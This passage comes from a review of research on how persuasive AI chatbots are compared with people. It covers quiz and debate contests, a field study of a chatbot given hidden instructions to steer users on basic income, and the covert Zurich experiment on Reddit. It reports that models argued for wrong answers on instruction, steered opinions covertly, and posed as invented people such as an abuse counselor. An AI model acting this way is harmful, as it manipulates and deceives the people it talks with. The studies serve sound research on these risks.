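The debate format also makes the result hard to compare with other experiments. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to end up closer to the side they had argued. Defending a position for ten minutes may well strengthen a person's belief in it, and an opponent would then have to offset that change before showing any effect. Many of the human opponents were also defending views they did not hold. When Salvi and colleagues kept only the opponents who agreed with their assigned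 side, GPT-4's advantage with personal data remained, but the interval ran from +6% to +367%.

GPT-4 was restricted too, by a prompt that limited it to one or two sentences at each stage. Its human opponents wrote more than it did, but in the later contests the models wrote several times as much as the people.

### Paid persuaders in a quiz with right answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had persuaders chat in real time with people taking a quiz. The quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. The human persuaders had an incentive too, since they earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Other papers often cite this study under the name of Philipp Schoenegger.

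The first experiment had 888 quiz takers. The software assigned 354 to a human persuader and 354 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while 180 worked alone. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. The questions covered trivia, common illusions and forecasts of future events.

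| Persuader argues for | Quiz takers who follow Claude | Quiz takers who follow a human | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |

Many quiz takers would have chosen the same answer anyway, so these percentages overstate the influence of both Claude and the human persuaders. People who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Claude raised that to 82.4% when it argued honestly and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued deceptively. Human persuaders raised it to 78.0% and lowered it to 62.4%.

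Claude's larger lead in deception does not necessarily mean that models are especially good at it. People who get 70% right can gain at most 30 points but lose up to 70, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limit on gains may have narrowed the differences between honest persuaders. The result does show that Claude's guardrails did not stop it from arguing for answers it had been told were wrong.

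A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. It recruited no new human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the people from the first experiment, on the two types of question that both experiments shared. DeepSeek did better at deception (34.7% against 28.2%), while its lead in honest persuasion could be due to chance. The researchers did not randomly assign quiz takers between the two experiments, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the result for Claude.

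Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about 1 point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. The human persuaders' results stayed level. DeepSeek's lead also shrank, from about 7 points.

Nearly all of the decline occurred when the models argued for wrong answers, where Claude lost 1.6 points per question. Quiz takers seem to have learned that their partner was unreliable. After staying at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, people followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. This analysis was exploratory, and people who resist once may be harder to persuade in general, but that would not explain why the drop appeared only with the models. Studies with a single conversation, the usual format in this field, cannot detect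 such an effect.

Claude wrote 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, so it is unclear how much the bonus motivated the humans. Liu and colleagues attribute part of Claude's success to its use of words that express total certainty, such as "completely" and "absolutely". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* later found evidence that counts against this explanation, since the AI used fewer such words than its human rivals and still won.

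### Why seven studies average out to parity

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the direct comparisons available by May 2025, which comprised 12 results from seven usable studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

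This average describes few of the individual studies well. About 76% of the variation among the results was beyond what chance would produce, so the studies were evidently measuring different things. Hölbling and colleagues considered whether the spread came from the model, the topic, or whether people had a conversation or read a single message. No single factor explained it, but together the three accounted for 82% of it. Models did better in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics.

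These explanations are reasonable, but 12 results are too few to establish them. All five results for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, and all three for Claude came from conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, and its single messages were about health while its conversations were about politics. The combined analysis therefore has little basis for separating the effects of model, format and topic. It also implies that the GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their statistical model may overfit, meaning that it is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in a small data set.

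The form of human persuasion also varies between studies. Nearly half of the participants came from the two immigration experiments by Chen and colleagues, where the human persuader appeared in a video and could not reply. Other studies compared short texts by GPT-3 with texts by people. An average of these studies and live contests is a fair summary of early research, but it cannot predict how a current model would do in conversation with a skilled opponent.

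Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes models as first catching up with ordinary persuaders and then overtaking the best ones. This is probably broadly right, since models have improved. But the contests also moved from short texts to long conversations, and some of the apparent progress may come from a format that suits models better.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

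*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares models with by far the strongest human persuaders. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and three universities ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders tried to change the views of 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. They published the first results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up.

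In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals and then chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all given the prompt that had worked best in earlier research, which told them to use facts and evidence.

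There were five classes of human persuader, and the researchers gave most of them considerable help:

- Ordinary survey workers had no preparation and only a small bonus to aim for.
- Tournament winners were survey workers who had come through four elimination rounds. The tournament began with 1,154 people, and roughly the best tenth went on to face the AI.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues by vote and had about eight hours of paid research time.
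- Coached debaters were 43 of the same people, who returned after a further eight hours of training.
- Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Performance bonuses | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 |
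| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | Prizes up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | Prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 per conversation | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | Prizes up to £1,000; about £10 per conversation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the person's effect relative to the AI's, so someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50. With these incentives, lack of effort is no longer a plausible explanation for the AI's lead. Selection and skill mattered, since the debaters moved opinion almost twice as far as ordinary survey workers, but every group of people was still much less persuasive than the AI.

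No individual human persuader seems to have been more persuasive than the AI. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each person, and the highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Most people held a couple of dozen conversations or fewer, so the statistical model pulls individual estimates toward the average for their group. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

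The AI was also ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different classes of human persuader.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how much each of their own conversations had changed opinions and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims.

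After coaching, the debaters were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. They had trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching, and trailed it by 4.1 afterward. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the AI's results across three experiments.) Because the debaters gained so little, the gap seems to have narrowed partly because the AI did slightly worse the second time.

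The other approach was to limit the AI's speed and message length. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and told it to write about as much as a debater.

Models do not follow word limits precisely, so the team adjusted the target every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far and p the share of the sample already collected, the next day's target is

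(E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p).

If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. The actual average was 55.

At this speed and length, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points. This comparison is the cleanest evidence about where the AI's advantage comes from, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the two versions. But the restriction changed speed and length together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Participants also had slightly longer exchanges with the restricted AI than with the coached debaters (6.4 turns compared with 4.7), so the AI still wrote more in total.

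The researchers think the number of factual claims explains the result. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were were each about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for the restricted AI. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

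The match is close, but one comparison doesn't fit it well. Coaching added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase that brought them to between four and five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something about long and immediate replies besides the number of claims contributes to the AI's lead. As with the earlier claim counts by Hackenburg and colleagues, no one has assigned the number of claims at random.

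Participants were poor judges of whether these claims were true. Whether they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

### Whether text chat favors the machine

The experiment with the restricted AI suggests that text chat favors the AI over human persuaders. A person has to read, think and type, while a model can produce a page of text before the other person has finished reading the first line. The debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds come to 34 words a minute. Someone speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute would get through almost 240 words in the same time, not far short of the AI's 294. A talking AI would also have to slow down to a pace that listeners could follow.

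The chat window also made persuading somewhat harder for people. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders could not begin typing until their partner had replied. Both rules make the experiment cleaner, but a campaign volunteer who sends text messages can paste in prepared answers and might lose by less than the debaters did.

The earlier contests fit the same pattern, though they differ in many other ways. Claude wrote five times as much as the human persuaders in the quiz and beat them. GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at a time in the debates, and it had no clear lead without personal data.

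None of the contests has tested speech, so it is unknown how much of the AI's lead would remain in a spoken contest, or whether people would win one. People might gain from their voice and presence, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites recent research that gives limited reason to expect this. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. In the text contests, people who relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions also did no better than those who relied on facts.

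Campaigns and charities already use written messages to persuade people, so an advantage in text has practical value. A larger gap between the experiments and ordinary life may be that all of these persuaders were strangers. People trust a message from a friend or a doctor more than one from a champion debater on Prolific. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships and capturing attention, which a 14-minute chat with a stranger barely tests.

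### Persuading without working out what the other person knows

Skilled human persuaders are thought to find out what someone knows and wants before choosing their arguments. This takes theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues tested whether o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, uses theory of mind when it persuades.

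One experiment used a game about three policy proposals. In one version, there were nine facts, covering each proposal's effect on the safety of AI systems, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knew all nine and wanted another player, the target, to choose proposal A. The target knew only five and initially preferred C. Learning two particular facts would lead the target to choose A, but learning all nine would lead the target to choose B, so a persuader who revealed everything would lose.

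In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that always chose the best proposal based on the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. The persuader could see the target's information and values in half of the games and had to ask about them in the rest. The second experiment replaced the program with people who played using assigned values, and in the third, people used their own values.

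| Target | Knowledge and values | Success rate, o3 | Success rate, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | visible | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | visible | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | visible | 94% | 54% |

When the target was a program, o3 did no better than chance in games where it had to find out what the target knew. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders (4.7 versus 6.1 per game) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). The same approach worked on people in the second experiment's hidden games, where o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still succeeded about half the time.

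Moore and colleagues then calculated what the program would have chosen given the same facts as the people in those games. It would have picked o3's proposal only 2% of the time. People's choices were almost never worse than the program's, so bad reasoning does not seem to explain why they were persuaded. They volunteered information that the program did not disclose. They could also go along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program always kept its first choice.

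o3's failure against the program is well supported, with about 200 games in each condition. The results with people are less certain. The researchers excluded 55% of the games in the second experiment and 65% in the third, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the values they were supposed to have. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games. When knowledge and values were hidden, o3's lead over humans could be due to chance in both experiments. The first experiment cannot show why o3 failed. The model may lack a working model of other minds, or it may be bad at planning several steps ahead or at dealing with such an unhelpful partner. Newer models may do better.

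Even so, the study helps explain why personal data add so little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. If a chatbot can persuade people by supplying plenty of information and letting them pick out what matters to them, having their personal details in advance helps little.

### Real donations, and opinions ten months later

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested canvassers at their own job, raising money for charity. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a conversation with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

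Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's lead was 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, but more of the lead came from donors giving larger amounts.

This is stronger evidence than a shift on a rating scale, because participants gave up money they could have kept. But the sums were tiny, and the researchers had only just given participants the money. Canvassers also normally speak to the people they ask to support a charity, so having to type kept them from using much of what they have practiced.

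In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policy proposals once more. Most of them did so about ten months after their conversations, and the others about five months after. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

| | AI (points) | Human persuaders (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 12.9 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
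| 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The AI's remaining effect was small but distinguishable from zero (interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the human persuaders' was not. This does not prove that opinions changed by an AI last longer, because if the human effect had faded at the same rate, about 1 point would have remained, well within the uncertainty of the estimate.

The researchers argue that a wish to please them can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That argument is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points could have been real changes of mind that faded, answers people gave to be agreeable, or both. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and decided again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on that second decision.

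## What happens over time and in everyday use

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot and asked for their opinions again a few minutes later. A chatbot that changes minds in this setting may still have little influence if people soon return to their old views, or if they rarely have such conversations when nobody pays them.

### How long the effects last

| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of effect remaining |
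|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories that participants named themselves | 2 months | nearly all |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | about 5 weeks | 49% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policy issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Presidential candidates | 1 month | about a third |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | British policy proposals | 5 to 10 months | about 15% |

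Changes in conspiracy beliefs seem to last longer than changes in political opinions, but the evidence for this comes mostly from the 2024 study. Part of the difference may also come from how researchers measure durability. "Nearly all" describes only the treated group's own ratings, while the other figures compare treated people with a comparison group, whose ratings can also change over time. In the study by Rabb and colleagues, durability was 80% by the first method and 49% by the second.

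If the difference is real, one likely reason is that people keep hearing opposing arguments about politics. Another is that a conspiracy theory often depends on a few factual claims, and someone who has learned why a claim is wrong may find it less convincing the next time. An opinion on the minimum wage depends on how a person weighs pay, jobs and prices, so a fact from a chatbot is just one more consideration and is easy to forget. Finally, participants in the conspiracy studies discussed theories they already believed, while Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the policy issues, which many participants may not have thought about again.

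None of these studies can separate the explanations. That would take an experiment that randomly assigned people to discuss either a conspiracy theory or a policy, with the same model and the same follow-up.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden aim

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under conditions much closer to everyday use. The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, for people to use in place of ChatGPT or Claude. They then emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. People who already used another AI could provide a document describing their preferences, so that the new chatbot had some information about them from the start.

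Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service, with small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- The control group (1,106 people) kept the ordinary chatbot.
- The stealth group (1,422) got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
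- The third group (632) kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or AI. In the hidden prompt, the researchers told the model to watch for such openings and add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation. If no opening came, the model was not to mention the policy. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

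Openings were rarer than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income. So the researchers added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and, a week later, suggested conversation topics about money and the economy. All three groups got both features, which kept the comparison fair, but the stealth group saw more arguments than it would have in ordinary use. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned at least once. At the earlier pace, that would have taken another 11 weeks.

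| Effect in the direction the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and only on the researchers' planned test, which looks for movement in one direction. The 1-point change in support could easily be chance. The researchers also detected no effect in seven weekly surveys during the treatment period, and no sign that one was building.

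### Rare arguments and weak ones

The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat effect. It compares everyone in the stealth group with everyone who had the ordinary chatbot, whether or not they saw an argument about basic income. This is the right figure for estimating what a company could achieve across all its users, but it combines how many people saw an argument with how far the argument moved them.

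To separate them, Velez and colleagues divided the effect by the difference in exposure. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% above because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly taking that side. If the hidden instructions affected only people who saw such an argument, the whole average effect came from about half the group:

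0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

The stealth method had roughly a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, partly because only about half of the stealth group saw an argument. If those people had moved as far as the people who had the open conversation, the stealth group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. So limited exposure explains a factor of about two in the gap, and the weaker effect on people who did see an argument explains a factor of about five.

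More exposure did not appear to make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings for persuasion the chatbot would find. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Even that top third averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, so the experiment shows little about frequent repetition.

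Length is probably one reason for the weak effect. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets has little room for the detailed evidence that works best in surveys.

Fading probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a stealth argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic within the previous 24 hours, the effect adjusted for exposure was 0.14, twice the figure for the whole group. These people were not randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive.

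The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first stealth effect was so small, so no one knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. If it had faded as much as the effects of the British policy conversations did, about 0.13 to 0.15 would have remained after a month, roughly four times the stealth effect instead of ten.

In a separate survey experiment, the same two models were able to persuade people. A single conversation moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. A pilot on the new service showed that hidden instructions can shift opinions when researchers make sure the conversation happens. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised its effects on mental health or gave a balanced account. The first version moved opinions 0.17 standard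 deviations further in favor of social media. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was too small to distinguish from zero.

### What users noticed, and the study's limits

People who used the stealth chatbot were slightly more inclined than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by 0.12 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The open conversation raised people's sense of a persuasion attempt much more, by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the stealth chatbot.

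Velez and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that a company that tried this could lose users. Trust in the service did not fall, and the stealth group sent about as many messages as the others, although the weekly payments would have kept many people using the service anyway.

Some aspects of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Basic income has had little attention from elected officials, and people would probably be harder to move on abortion or in a presidential race. The payments and added features also created more opportunities for persuasion. Other aspects probably reduced the effect. The researchers deliberately kept the prompt restrained, and they neither trained the models to persuade nor steered them toward biased sources. Four weeks is a short time to build trust, and participants had read in the consent form that they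 might encounter persuasive information.

### Warnings and suspicion of bias

That last limitation could matter because people who expect persuasion can be harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand told some participants, in a short warning before a political conversation, that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

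The warnings reduced opinion change by an estimated 48% (interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the AI would argue made no clear further difference, and general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

The 48% is an average of percentages from different topics. On a 100-point scale, the average reduction was about 2 points, while opinions moved an average of 8.4 points without a warning. Together these suggest a reduction of about a quarter, although the 8.4 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The experiments provide good evidence that a warning reduces persuasion, but "half" is a rough estimate of the reduction.

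A warning made no clear difference in the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues. However, that warning only stated the AI's aim, while the newer warning also said that the AI's information might be biased. Orchinik and Rand also suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a more partisan kind of suspicion. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control makes housing more affordable or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was told to argue for the economists' view and to remain truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph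 of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Without any message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who had read the message stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

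In both studies, chatbots still changed opinions after the warning, so suspicion reduces persuasion without preventing it. Suspicion can also make mistaken beliefs harder to correct, as when DiGiuseppe and Robison's message made people less receptive to a chatbot that was trying to correct one. Neither study tested whether warnings help people tell good arguments from bad ones.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

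Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of participants knowing about the experiment by telling nobody. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI accounts to post in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the software randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalized replies also used the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In each case the software produced 16 candidates, an AI judge picked the best one,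 and an account posted it after a random delay.

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025 and told members on April 26. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, an abuse counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked beforehand.

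The Zurich team acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harmful content. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, object that the team also falsely told the models that the users had consented. The bioethicist Samia Hurst said in an interview with Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), that researchers must tell participants about possible risks, even low ones.

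Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university's ethics committee, which reviewed the project in advance, called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also complained that the team later switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

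The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then apologized, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

Even if the team had published them, the results would be weak evidence that AI is more persuasive than people. The human figure comes from ordinary users who chose which posts to answer, so the comparison with AI was not randomized. The draft also leaves out posts that users later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unwelcome reply, the delta rates would be too high. A delta is a public gesture of thanks as well as a sign of a changed mind, and the researchers had no private ratings of users' views from before or after the replies.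 Alpert and Adams add that some of the accounts awarding deltas could have been bots.

The false identities are another problem. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the AI comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 43% of them. Honest human users could not invent a useful life story for every argument, so the comparison was partly between truthful and untruthful persuaders. The released comments are not labeled by type or model, so outsiders cannot check how much the inventions helped.

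The comparison among the three kinds of AI reply is more reliable because the software assigned them at random. Personalized and generic replies did almost equally well, which fits the small benefit of personal data found in the much larger British study. But with fewer than 500 posts divided among three groups, the experiment could not have detected a modest difference.

### Chatbots with no instructions to persuade

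Most everyday chatbots have no hidden political instructions, but they may still influence people who discuss politics with them. *DeliberationBench* compared this influence with the results of deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens read balanced materials, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts, and organizers survey them before and after. In the experiment, six models acted as discussion partners. Each of 4,088 Americans talked with one of them about proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the behavior of chatbots.

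About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On political questions, the average person's answer moved by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure overstates the effect because it counts movement in either direction and doesn't subtract the movement in the control group.

Conversations with the models tended to raise support for the proposals that had gained support through deliberation. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and compelling than the others.

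Deliberation in the original polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but conversations with chatbots left it practically unchanged. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the chatbots may have agreed too readily with each user, whereas a deliberative poll makes people listen to others who disagree. They did not test this explanation.

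*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found no detectable shift toward a model's own politics after ordinary, unsteered conversations. When the researchers steered conversations with the same models, voters moved 3.5 percentage points toward the model's position. This is compatible with *DeliberationBench*, because people can change their minds on particular proposals, some to the left and some to the right, without moving toward the model's side overall.

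### Whether laboratory effects predict real influence

Researchers broadly agree that chatbots can change political opinions in surveys, but they disagree about how much this matters outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Velez and colleagues give figures from their own service and from an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections.

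| Subject | Service | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Experimental chatbot | 0.04% |
| Immigration | Experimental chatbot | 0.3% |
| Midterm elections | Experimental chatbot | 0.7% |
| Economic problems | Experimental chatbot | 1.8% |
| Request for a voting recommendation | Claude | 0.01% |
| Elections or voting | Claude | 0.51% |
| Politics, public policy or social issues | Claude | 5.75% |

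People who do raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

These percentages make political conversations seem rarer than they are for individual users. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. At the rates for Claude, an average of 0.4 of those would be about elections and 4.6 would touch on politics or social issues. In the field experiment, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, but 60% of the group's members saw at least one mention.

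A more worried paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, concludes that the open question is "how, where, and on whose behalf this capability will be exercised" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). The answer could change quickly, since more people are turning to chatbots for everyday decisions and a company could train its model to persuade instead of relying on a prompt. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

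Campaigns also do not have to wait for people to raise politics with an assistant. The Zurich accounts joined existing arguments, and according to the team's draft, users did not publicly suspect them for months. The field experiment shows that a company would have difficulty moving opinions through occasional remarks in an ordinary assistant, which is the danger many people had in mind, but it does not test campaigns that seek people out in this way.

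Average influence depends on the share of people who have a persuasive conversation, how far it moves them and how much of the change lasts. Suppose 5% of voters had an open conversation as effective as the one in the field experiment (0.36 standard deviations), and 40% of the effect remained on election day. The average effect would then be about 0.14 standard deviations among the voters who had the conversation, and about 0.007 across all voters (0.05 × 0.36 × 0.40).

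Survey experiments have measured the second quantity many times and the third less often. The 5% figure is invented because there is little evidence on how many people would have such a conversation if nobody paid them. Velez and colleagues therefore recommend that future tests also measure how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use.

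## How developers test their own models

Developers can test a model before anyone else has access to it. They usually want to know whether it is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards or a delayed release. Their persuasion tests range from experiments with thousands of people to games in which one model tries to persuade another. Anthropic published its study in 2024. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk in 2025. The most recent tests come from Google DeepMind and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

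### Claude against human writers

In Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues tested single messages. They chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm opinions, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. Each topic had one claim in favor and one against, for a total of 56 claims.

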